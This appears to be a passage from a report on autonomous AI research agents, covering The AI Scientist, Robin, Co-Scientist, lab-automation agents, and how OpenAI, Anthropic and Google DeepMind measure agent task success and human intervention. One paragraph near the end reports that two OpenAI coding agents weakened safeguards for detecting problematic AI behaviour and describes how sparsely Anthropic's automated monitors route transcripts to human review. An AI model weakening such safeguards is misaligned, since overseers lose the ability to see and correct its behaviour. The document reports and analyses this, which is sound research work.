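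The system next checks the idea against published work. The model writes a query for Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, reads the results and refines the query, for up to ten rounds. The system discards an idea that is too similar to an existing paper. The scaffold requires the search and sets the database and the maximum number of rounds, but the model chooses the search terms. An idea that isn't new can therefore pass if the model doesn't think of the name under which it was published.

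### Experiments

The version that starts from human code runs up to five experiments in order. If one crashes, the scaffold sends the error message to a coding assistant, which gets four attempts to fix the code. After each experiment, the model writes notes in the style of a laboratory journal. These notes are the system's memory of the project, and it uses them in later experiments and in writing the paper.

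The template-free version has a more elaborate procedure with four stages, each of which ends by a rule that the developers wrote:

1. In the preliminary investigation, the system tries to get a basic version of the experiment working. The stage ends when a prototype has run successfully.
2. The system then tunes the hyperparameters, which are settings such as how far each training step changes the network. It stops when training has become stable and the code has worked on at least two datasets.
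3. It carries out the main experiments until it has used up the computing budget for the stage.
4. It finishes with ablation studies, in which it removes or changes one component at a time to see what that component contributes. Here too the budget decides when to stop.

Within each stage, the system searches a tree of experiments. Each node is one attempt, with its plan, code, results and figures. Claude Sonnet 4 writes the plan and code, and the scaffold runs the code for at most an hour. If the code crashes, the scaffold labels the node buggy. If it works, the system graphs the results and GPT-4o inspects the graphs. The node is also labeled buggy if a graph has a missing legend or a misleading axis.

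The scaffold then chooses several nodes to develop in parallel. With a preset probability, it picks a buggy node, which the model tries to repair. Otherwise, GPT-4o picks the most promising working node based on its performance, how the training went and the quality of its graphs, and Claude Sonnet 4 writes an improved version. At the end of a stage, a model picks the best experiment so far, and the next stage starts a new tree from it.

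In one such run, the agent studied how to stop a neural network from relying on shortcuts, features that are easy to learn but misleading. The first experiment used images of handwritten digits, coloured so that the colour gave away the digit, and tested whether slowing down part of the learning would make the network less dependent on colour. In later nodes, the agent adjusted how much the learning was slowed, fixed a crash, and added photographs of celebrities and then of birds. In one node, it rebalanced the data so that every combination of colour and digit would have examples. In the last stage, it varied the length of a warm-up period, among other things.

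The models wrote all of these experiments, and nobody told them in advance to consider empty combinations of colour and digit. But some habits that would look like good scientific judgement in a trace come from the scaffold. For example, the scaffold has a type of node that repeats an experiment with different random numbers so that the system can report an average and a spread. Three repetitions in the trace therefore show that the developers care about chance variation. Ending an experiment because it had answered its question would be one sign that the system aims to learn, but the system does not end its main experiments for that reason.

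### The paper and the Automated Reviewer

The system writes the paper by filling in a standard conference template from its notes and graphs. It searches for related work in up to 20 rounds and writes a reason for including each citation. In the template-free version, a reasoning model drafts the whole paper, then revises it with comments from GPT-4o on whether the figures match their captions. The scaffold's prompts contain detailed guidance for each section and for particular venues, including one workshop whose organizers wanted negative results. A complete run takes from several hours to more than 15.

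A separate program, the Automated Reviewer, then assesses the manuscript. OpenAI's o4-mini writes five reviews according to the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The model then acts as a senior reviewer, combining the five reviews and recommending acceptance or rejection. The developers tested the program on papers submitted to ICLR, another leading conference, which publishes its decisions. They divided these papers into those from before the model's knowledge cutoff, which might have been in its training data, and later ones, which could not have been.

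| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Share of rejected papers it accepts | Share of accepted papers it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.66 | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | 0.69 | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers | 0.66 | 52% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight:

balanced accuracy = 1 − ½ (false acceptance rate + false rejection rate)

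Accepting or rejecting papers at random scores about 0.5, as does rejecting every paper. The human figures come from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two separate committees judged the same submissions, about a tenth of the total. They therefore measure agreement between committees at a different conference, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact.

Sakana AI, the Tokyo company where The AI Scientist began, concludes from these results that the Automated Reviewer "matches human performance". Its average of the two error rates does match, but it makes the opposite mistakes. The human committees rejected about half of the papers that the other committee accepted, whereas the program accepts about half of the papers that a conference rejected. If a conference received 100 papers and would accept 32, the ICLR rate in 2025, the program would accept about 27 of those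 32 and 35 of the other 68, given its error rates for that year. It is therefore a poor filter for a system that can produce papers overnight, since more than half of the papers it accepted would be ones the conference had rejected.

The developers also used the Automated Reviewer to compare versions of The AI Scientist. Scores rose with the release date of the base model, which accounted for about half of the variation, and with the number of experiments in the search tree. A reviewer that scores every paper too high by the same amount can still detect a trend. The harder problem is that the scores are based only on the manuscript, so a newer model may score higher just by describing the same flawed experiment more convincingly.

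### The peer-review test

The AI Scientist's developers also submitted three of its papers to human reviewers at I Can't Believe It's Not Better, an ICLR 2025 workshop that was about the limits of deep learning and welcomed negative results. The organisers agreed to the experiment. They told reviewers that some submissions came from an AI system, without saying which ones, and let them opt out of reading these. The workshop reviewed 43 papers, including the three by The AI Scientist.

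The best of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which was above the average acceptance threshold and in the top 45 per cent. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the developers withdrew it, as they had planned to do with any AI-generated paper. The Decoder's *AI-generated paper passes peer review before planned withdrawal* gives its title as "Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization". The paper reported that a method for improving a network had not worked. The other two papers did not reach the threshold.

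Nobody edited the ideas, code or text of the three papers, but people selected the most promising outputs at each stage. They checked whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and whether the manuscript had the right format. Lu and colleagues argue that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with others and at greater cost. That's true, and it supports the claim that a machine wrote a paper that passed review, but it doesn't show how often the machine does so. Several of the developers read many generated papers to choose three, so the success rate of one in three applies only to a shortlist, and the rate for everything the system wrote is presumably lower. In checking the code, people also made a judgement that the system often gets wrong by itself.

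The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, against 32 per cent for the main conference. At the workshop's rate, about two of three ordinary papers would get in on average, but one or none would get in about a fifth of the time by chance. The test is therefore too small to show whether the system's papers were worse than average or as good. The developers reviewed the three papers themselves and judged one good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

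They report that The AI Scientist often produces naive or underdeveloped ideas, implements its main idea incorrectly, makes other experimental errors and lacks methodological rigour. It also repeats figures and invents or misattributes citations. The Decoder reports that it once credited a well-known type of network from 1997 to a textbook from 2016. A reader can catch a wrong citation or a repeated figure, but may be unable to detect an implementation mistake from the paper alone.

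### Laboratory research

Machine-learning experiments run entirely on computers, so The AI Scientist can carry out its own. Chemistry and biology experiments require a person or machine to handle materials. Coscientist, which Daniil Boiko and three colleagues published in 2023, controlled laboratory equipment, while Google's similarly named Co-Scientist leaves the lab work to people.

Coscientist planned and designed its experiments as well as running code and equipment, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences*. It needed only a request in ordinary language to start. Its base model, GPT-4, looked up a procedure on the web, consulted the manual for a liquid-handling robot and wrote the program that operated the robot. In its best-known test, Coscientist carried out two standard reactions that join carbon atoms, and mass spectrometry showed that the expected products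 had formed. People still moved the plates of samples between instruments. Chemists had known both reactions for decades, so the test showed that the system could carry out an experiment but did not produce a new finding.

#### Robin

Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, generates hypotheses but does not write papers, according to *The more you automate, the less you see*, which compares such systems by research stage. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used the system to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness.

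Robin read 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms of the disease that one could study in cells. It settled on phagocytosis, the process by which a cell engulfs material, in a layer of cells at the back of the eye. After reading about 400 more papers, it suggested 30 existing drugs that might increase it. A language model then compared the drugs two at a time, in 300 of the 435 possible pairs, and the scaffold turned the verdicts into a ranking. It did this by finding a strength s for each drug such that

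P(drug i beats drug j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

agreed as well as possible with the verdicts. Such a ranking records the judge's preferences. The developers did test the judge against experts, and on average about seven of its ten favourites were also among the experts' ten. When it saw the same pair again, it gave the same answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the experts, although a judge can also be consistently wrong.

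Human researchers tested the top five candidates. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because these were available. The compound Y-27632 increased phagocytosis, as a paper in Robin's literature search had already reported. Robin then recommended measuring which genes the compound affected, and its data-analysis agent, Finch, found that a gene for pumping fats out of cells had become three times as active. Ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma, performed best in a second round of ten drugs. Ghareeb and colleagues write that nobody had proposed it for dry macular degeneration before.

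In Finch's analysis, ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while a human scientist who analysed the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. Both analyses favour the drug, but their estimates of its effect differ by a factor of more than four. The human analysis had one extra step, removing background signal, but the background was minimal, so this doesn't obviously explain the gap. Finch's results also vary from run to run, and Robin can launch ten analyses and look for a consensus. This reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct a mistake in method that all ten runs share.

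Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, say that people carried out the physical experiments but that the intellectual framework was "entirely AI-driven". This slightly overstates the AI's role. Experts wrote the prompts that Finch needs for reliable results, and scientists told it which type of analysis to perform. The scientists' choice of beads also changed what the experiment measured.

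When Nature published the work in May 2026, FutureHouse added that it had validated results in cells taken directly from human tissue. Robin had also proposed using an experimental drug, KL001, to increase phagocytosis by altering the cells' daily rhythm. Neither result shows that a patient's vision would improve. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that Robin's developers do not consider ripasudil a "move-37" moment, a reference to a famously original move by AlphaGo, and that the drug needs further validation.

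FutureHouse's spin-off Edison Scientific followed Robin in late 2025 with Kosmos, which involves no bench work. Kosmos receives a dataset and a broad objective, then alternates between analysing the data and reading papers for up to 12 hours, while its agents share a structured record of their findings. Its developers asked independent scientists to check statements from its reports, and the scientists judged about 79 per cent of the statements accurate.

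#### Google's Co-Scientist

Nature published Google's system alongside Robin. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes how a scientist states a goal and a supervisor agent distributes the work among six kinds of specialist, all copies of Gemini 2.0 with different instructions. One kind generates hypotheses, another reviews them, and a third ranks them by staging debates between pairs. The others refine the leading hypotheses, group similar ones, and summarise the reviews for use in the next round. The scientist can add comments or ideas at any point.

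The ranking uses Elo ratings, as chess does. Over 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses kept rising as the system spent more time. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings do not come from any independent standard. On 11 goals, experts compared Co-Scientist's proposals with those of three ordinary language models. They slightly preferred Co-Scientist's, which had the best average rank, 2.36 on a scale from 1 to 4, where a random order would give 2.5.

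The laboratory tests are better evidence. In the first, Co-Scientist ranked existing drugs as possible treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and oncologists chose five from the top 30. Three inhibited leukaemia cells and two did little or nothing. One of the three, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit by itself in patients with advanced disease, and Co-Scientist proposed giving it earlier in the disease.

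As a harder test, the researchers asked for drugs with no previous laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts selected three, and one of them, KIRA6, was effective. It halved growth at 10 nanomolar in one line of leukaemia cells, compared with 180 nanomolar in non-leukaemia control cells. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise this 18-fold difference. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug harmed the control cells at a lower concentration than it harmed those cancer cells. In two of seven drug combinations, the drugs worked better together than separately in both cell lines tested.

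The second test was a search for treatments for liver fibrosis, or scarring. Co-Scientist proposed three targets and drugs that act on them, and drugs for two of the targets reduced scarring in small clusters of human liver cells. Google DeepMind reports that Gary Peltz, the Stanford researcher who ran the experiment, had also selected two drugs from his own reading and experience, and neither helped. Co-Scientist's better result is encouraging, but with so few drugs it could easily be luck.

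In the third test, researchers compared Co-Scientist's answer with a result they already had. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how certain pieces of DNA spread among species of bacteria. Before the group published, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, which produced five hypotheses in two days. The first was the group's own conclusion, that the DNA acquires tails from different viruses and uses them to enter new hosts. This answer is credible because of the group's experiments, since Co-Scientist did none. Co-Scientist was also given a question that experts already considered worth asking.

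*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people may mistake a hypothesis that is ready for testing for a broader discovery. Co-Scientist's successes are real, but they are results in cells and don't establish the broader claims one would like to make. Gottweis and colleagues list many reasons why a drug that works in a dish may fail in a patient. They add that the system relies mostly on open-access papers and has little access to negative results, which laboratories seldom publish.

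#### Closer to the instruments

Later in 2026, Google connected Co-Scientist to a partly automated reactor that grows thin films from vapour, to find a safer way to make MXenes, a family of very thin materials (Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues, *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, 2026). The reactor produced a layered material that resembles a MXene, but the researchers have not yet confirmed its atomic structure. The system also adapted recipes to the laboratory's equipment, and three known semiconductors grew as single layers at the first attempt. In biology, it predicted the patterns that engineered bacteria would form as they spread, and the predictions matched unpublished laboratory measurements.

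In *Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent*, Bauer, Whalen and colleagues (2026) give their agent more of the practical work. Given brief instructions, it plans measurements that last several days, operates instruments at very low temperatures, analyses the data and writes a report. They demonstrated this on several devices made from a semiconductor one or two layers thick, using a scaffold designed to keep the instruments safe. The agent does the work of a skilled experimenter, though physicists already know how to make this kind of measurement.

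### How much of the path the model plans

In The AI Scientist, people set the order of the stages and the models decide what to do within each one. Lu and colleagues fairly describe this structure as looser than a detailed workflow, since the models can try almost anything within a stage. That freedom does not amount to planning in Dung's sense. The AI Scientist builds a working prototype before its main experiments because the first stage requires one, regardless of what the models expect to gain from it. The models do write their own plans for the whole project and for each experiment. But when choosing what to develop next, the system favours whichever working experiment looks best at that moment, which is weak evidence of looking ahead. An experimenter could learn more by removing the four stages and seeing whether the models still built a prototype first.

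Robin's developers made almost the opposite change. At first they let the model decide which tool to call next. It almost always called the tools in the same order, so they replaced that part of the system with a fixed program, which was more stable and easier to use. The results therefore hardly depended on the model's freedom to choose. The model may still have been planning, since a system that plans could also choose the same order each time for a familiar task. Testing whether it could plan would require a project in which the usual order was wrong, such as one where the first experiment ruled out the mechanism that all the candidate drugs were meant to affect.

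The answer also depends on the scaffold, and scaffolds are changing. Google DeepMind notes that early scaffolds gave detailed instructions for planning and using tools, and often didn't work well with later models. Codex, the programming agent described earlier, runs a loop with no research stages. If such an agent builds a baseline, tests it and only then tries a new method, the order must come from the model or the user's instructions. Its traces are therefore better evidence about planning than those of The AI Scientist, even when the resulting paper is worse.

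The systems rank in a different order by their effect on the world. Robin and the first version of Co-Scientist produced the results that matter most to medicine, but they acted only by giving information to people, which Dung counts as no efficacy. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that both teams intend to always keep a scientist in the loop. The scientists did the manual work and also chose which proposals to test experimentally. The AI Scientist runs its experiments without such help, but only on computers, so it has low efficacy on Dung's scale. Coscientist and the agent built by Bauer and colleagues rank higher because they operate physical instruments, although neither project aimed to answer a new scientific question.

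Efficacy can also change without any change in planning. Gottweis and colleagues hope to connect Co-Scientist to automated laboratories that would test its hypotheses and return the results. The same model, with the same instructions and planning ability, would then have a much greater effect on the world.

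## How much research work agents finish and how often people step in

Developers chose which results from The AI Scientist, Robin and Co-Scientist to publish, so those projects do not show how often a research agent finishes ordinary work. AI laboratories have better evidence because their researchers now give agents many of the tasks involved in building the next models. A laboratory can count how many of these tasks its agents finish and how often they need an intervention, a step in which a person corrects, redirects or helps the agent. But the laboratory also sells the agents and decides which counts to release, so how it counts matters as much as the totals.

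### Tasks at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person a few days. The definition does not set a minimum success rate or limit how much help the system can get. A system that finished one in five three-day tasks, with a researcher correcting it every few hours, could arguably qualify.

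The same post contains more informative data. OpenAI used an AI agent, which it calls an agentic classifier, to judge whether researchers' coding agents had succeeded at their tasks. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July in several of these groups. But over the latest six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours.

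In November OpenAI published a follow-up with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), using an updated method and a stricter measure, the share of tasks that agents completed without any intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), that share rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that take a human two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

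Simple arithmetic connects the two measures. Let S be the share of tasks that succeed with or without help, and I the share of those successes in which a person intervened. The unaided success rate is then

U = S × (1 − I)

If I is more than one half, total success (S) is more than twice unaided success (U). In March, when unaided success was 13 per cent, total success on the longer tasks would then have been above 26 per cent, provided that the September and November methods are similar enough to combine. S is the more useful measure for a laboratory that uses agents as assistants, while U shows what the agents can do alone.

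The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. One plausible reason is that a failing training run often resembles earlier failures, whereas serving code has to fit into a large system that the agent sees only in part. The summary of *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) wrongly describes the second result as agents failing 75 per cent of such tasks. That 75 per cent also includes any tasks that agents finished with help.

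The September post also reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. Before June, agents' total running time had been below total human working time. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this does not make research three times faster. An agent that runs for 16 hours adds two workdays whether it finds a result or keeps repeating the same mistake, and four agents on one problem add four times as much as one.

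The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the average had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day by October. OpenAI's November post sensibly lists agent usage among the inputs to research. It lists lines of code changed and experiments among the outputs, but these measure activity more than findings. For instance, experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, and OpenAI notes that its available computing power had also grown.

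### How delegation and grading affect the success rate

Agents' overall success rate can rise without the agents improving, because it depends on which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose agents succeed on 79 per cent of monitoring tasks and 25 per cent of serving-code tasks. If researchers delegate equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 52 per cent. If they then learn to keep more of the serving code for themselves, so that monitoring makes up three quarters of delegated tasks, the rate rises to 65.5 per cent.

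OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for this, since a three-hour monitoring job and a three-hour coding job fall into the same group. According to the September post, researchers delegated more high-level and longer tasks as the year went on, which could instead lower the success rate and hide some real improvement.

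The September rates also leave out every task whose outcome the classifier could not determine. If agents attempt 100 tasks and the classifier can determine the outcome of 60, of which 30 succeeded, the reported rate is 50 per cent. The true rate could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent, depending on the other 40. The omitted tasks are unlikely to be a random sample, because it is fairly easy to tell whether a program runs and much harder to tell whether an analysis reached the right conclusion or an idea was worth a week's work. The published rates therefore probably describe the research tasks that are easiest to check.

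A task that looks successful may turn out not to be. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. Ordinary delegated research may never be checked that closely.

People who use the agents have mixed opinions of them. In interviews for the November post, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". Yet in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. These views are compatible because an agent with poor judgement about what to try can still save a researcher days of programming.

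### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a broad instruction while people supervise. Claude led about 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. None of the measured work reached AL5.

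*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, messages and other documents, and organised them into 542 broader and narrower categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. OpenAI's success rates have the weakness of covering only tasks that researchers had chosen to delegate, which Anthropic avoided by sampling from its model-development work in general. But a Claude model graded Claude's share of the work, and it would distort the whole index if it misjudged how much engineers contributed.

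Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It reported that some components were becoming automated but that humans were still involved.

According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI generates three quarters of new code across Google, and human developers review it. This figure sounds less cautious, but it is compatible with the report's findings. If an agent writes every line of a change, the whole change is AI-generated by line count, even if a person told the agent which files to alter and rejected its first two attempts.

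These percentages measure different things, so ranking the laboratories by them would be a mistake. Google's 75 per cent is a share of new code, and OpenAI's 46 per cent is a share of delegated tasks of a particular length. Anthropic's 26 per cent is a share of all the work, weighted by human working time, and allows for supervision.

Google DeepMind's public account also changed within weeks. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI systems were helping to improve their successors and called this a major factor in the quality and pace of the Gemini 4 models. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that he did not say the process runs on its own. Agents may have improved during those weeks, but AI could also contribute a great deal to each model while computing power or human decisions still limit the overall pace.

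For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's performance data, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

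This is a better measure of research output than running time because it concerns how good the resulting models are, but the estimate is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if models from other laboratories are included. METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

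### Time horizons

METR also publishes a measure that doesn't depend on what researchers choose to delegate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task and fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. One can write the curve as

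p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where p(t) is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half.

Suppose an agent attempts many tasks of four different lengths, with these results:

| Time a person needs | Agent's success rate | Odds of success |
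|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 8 hours | 20% | 1 to 4 |

The agent fails a third of the one-hour tasks, so its odds of success at that length are two to one. The odds halve each time the length doubles, so they must be even at two hours. The agent's time horizon is therefore two hours, although it never attempted a two-hour task. The horizon measures a task's length by the time a person would need, not the time the agent takes, so the agent may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes or take all night. It succeeds at least four times out of five only on tasks of 30 minutes or less.

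The same calculation puts the 50 per cent horizon for tasks delegated at OpenAI at roughly 50 minutes for March and two and a quarter hours for October. These figures come from a curve through the unaided success rates of the two groups, using their midpoints on a logarithmic scale, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. Two points are too few for a proper fit, and the effects of delegation and grading still apply. Even so, the October figure is well short of the few days in OpenAI's definition of a research intern, although that definition allows for human help, which the unaided rates exclude.

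METR's original paper estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. As agents improved, METR needed longer tasks to test them, so its January revision increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). It had timed people on only five of those 31, so for most long tasks METR, like OpenAI, relies on estimates of how long a person would take. The results for strong models are therefore uncertain. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times before the revision.

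The measurements also lag behind the models. METR warns that it may publish a result long after a model's release or skip the model. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* charts METR's results for 26 models, the newest of which dates from April 2026. METR's latest estimate is thus for an older generation of models than OpenAI's researchers had in October.

### Scores on research benchmarks

A benchmark gives every agent the same tasks and usually allows no human help, so the score doesn't depend on what people choose to delegate. MLE-bench, for example, consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to build the most accurate program. In one competition, the agent has to identify chemicals from rotated pictures of their molecules. OpenAI normally gives the agent 24 hours for each competition and counts how often its entry would have won at least a bronze medal.

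OpenAI reports MLE-bench results for one attempt and for several attempts, and the two can differ greatly. If an agent has a 20 per cent chance of a medal on each attempt and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one medal in six attempts is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74 per cent. The higher figure is realistic when a researcher can score every attempt and keep the best one. In an open-ended project without a reliable score, the researcher would have no easy way to tell which of the six results was good.

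PostTrainBench is closer to the laboratories' own work. Agents train small published models further to improve their scores on tests of mathematics and other skills. *AI R&D Automation*, a summary from spring 2026, reports an improvement of 25 to 28 per cent for the best agents, compared with 51 per cent for versions that people had tuned. Those agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken.

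The same summary reports that agents did far better than people on a different task. Claude Mythos Preview made a training program run 52 times as fast, whereas a person could make it four times as fast in four to eight hours. Speed is easy to measure after every change, so an agent can try hundreds of changes and keep those that help. An agent tuning a model for several skills at once probably has less clear guidance about what to try next.

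People have already done part of the research in all of these benchmarks by choosing the problem and deciding what counts as a better answer. A high score also doesn't guarantee that the agent reasoned from its evidence, since agents produce some benchmark answers without using the data at all.

### Autonomy or reliability

Agents' unaided success on the longer tasks at OpenAI nearly tripled in seven months. This could mean that the agents became more autonomous, or only that they became more reliable at work people had assigned them.

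Agents may finish more work simply because they have become more reliable, since errors add up over a task. If a task has ten points at which something can go wrong, an agent that handles each one correctly 81.5 per cent of the time gets through all ten in about 13 per cent of attempts (0.815¹⁰). At 90 per cent, it gets through all ten in about 35 per cent of attempts. A modest fall in the error rate would therefore produce the entire increase that OpenAI reported, without any change in who makes the important decisions. Finishing without help is also not enough to show agency, since a dishwasher does so in nearly every cycle.

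OpenAI's data on what agents write fit this reading. The September post sorts the agents' output tokens by Epoch AI's six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Work in every phase grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. Token counts are a poor measure of planning, since a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence and the project's code takes thousands of tokens. But people still set the research priorities, so there is little reason to think the agents' few planning tokens included those decisions.

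The case for autonomy starts from what the agent does at the ten difficult points. A dishwasher follows the same cycle whatever is inside it, but an agent that works for hours may meet a crash, a missing file or a result that contradicts its plan, and has to choose a suitable response without advance instructions for each one. These choices may well meet Dung's criterion for high autonomy, which is that a system's behaviour depends more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in. People judge human researchers similarly. A supervisor who checks on a student daily in the first year and monthly in the third would call the student more independent, even if the thesis topic had never changed.

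A count of interventions can't settle the matter because it counts very different kinds of help equally. In the film-review case, supplying a missing password and telling the agent to look for reviews that appear in both files each count as one intervention, although the second is the most important decision in the project. The Rundown AI describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the repair. If the engineer's answer counts as an intervention, an agent that asks permission will score worse than one that goes ahead without asking.

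People may also fail to intervene because they don't see what the agent is doing. In an October incident report, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards for detecting problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. At Anthropic, most of the monitoring is automated. IT之家 reports that an automatic monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, but only about 50 go to a human reviewer. A low rate of human intervention in such a laboratory is partly a result of how little of the work people review.

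Laboratories could make the two readings easier to tell apart by publishing both the total success rate and the share of successes that needed help. Unaided success could have risen from 13 to 35 per cent because total success rose from 26 to 70 per cent, with half of the successes still needing help. The same rise could have occurred if total success stayed at 40 per cent and the share of successes that needed help fell from about two thirds to one eighth. The second pattern would be better evidence of autonomy, although researchers might also have given more of their help at the start by writing more detailed instructions.

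Researchers could test for this by giving an agent the same task twice, once with a full procedure and once with only the goal, and arranging for the obvious method to fail halfway through. If the agent succeeds only with the full procedure, people are still making the decisions, just earlier. If it finds another method by itself, it has autonomy over the means. That would be enough for some of the profiles of agency described earlier, but not for van Lier and Muñoz-Gil. They expect an agent to develop new goals, and an agent could finish every assigned task without help and never do so.

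## How research agents reason from hypothesis to conclusion

An agent can finish a research task without help and still have reached its answer by guesswork. In April 2026, Ríos-García and colleagues reported, from more than 25,000 runs, that research agents often ignored results they had gathered and seldom revised their hypotheses. They blamed the base model and concluded that better scaffolds alone could not fix the problem. Later work on newer models supports much of what they found about the agents' reasoning, but there is now good evidence against their conclusion about scaffolds.

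The study covered OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since overtaken all three. Each model ran in two scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as a single stream of text. In the other scaffold, it passes tool calls in a separate, structured format.

The tasks came from eight scientific domains. In four of them, such as molecular simulation, the route to the answer is known and the agent has to follow it correctly. In a fifth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, the agent must search among many possible routes. In the other three, the agent must infer something hidden: the structure of a molecule from its spectra (the problem DENDRAL worked on), the ions in a solution, or the layout of a circuit. The best agents scored close to full marks on the guided simulations. On the broadest versions of the spectra and ion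 tasks, none reached 60 per cent.

### Turning a trace into a graph

Ríos-García and colleagues studied the reasoning itself by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps of each trace by their role in an inquiry. The film-review case illustrates the labels.

| Label | What it marks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | An explanation that the agent could revise | The program has memorised 400 reviews |
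| Test | An action that seeks information | Scoring the 400 and the other 1,600 separately |
| Evidence | What a tool returns | 99 per cent and 89 per cent |
| Judgement | An interpretation of the evidence | The shared reviews raise the score |
| Update | A change from one hypothesis to a revised one | Blaming easy reviews instead, if the gap had survived retraining |
| Commitment | Holding to an answer without enough support | Reporting memorisation without retraining the program |

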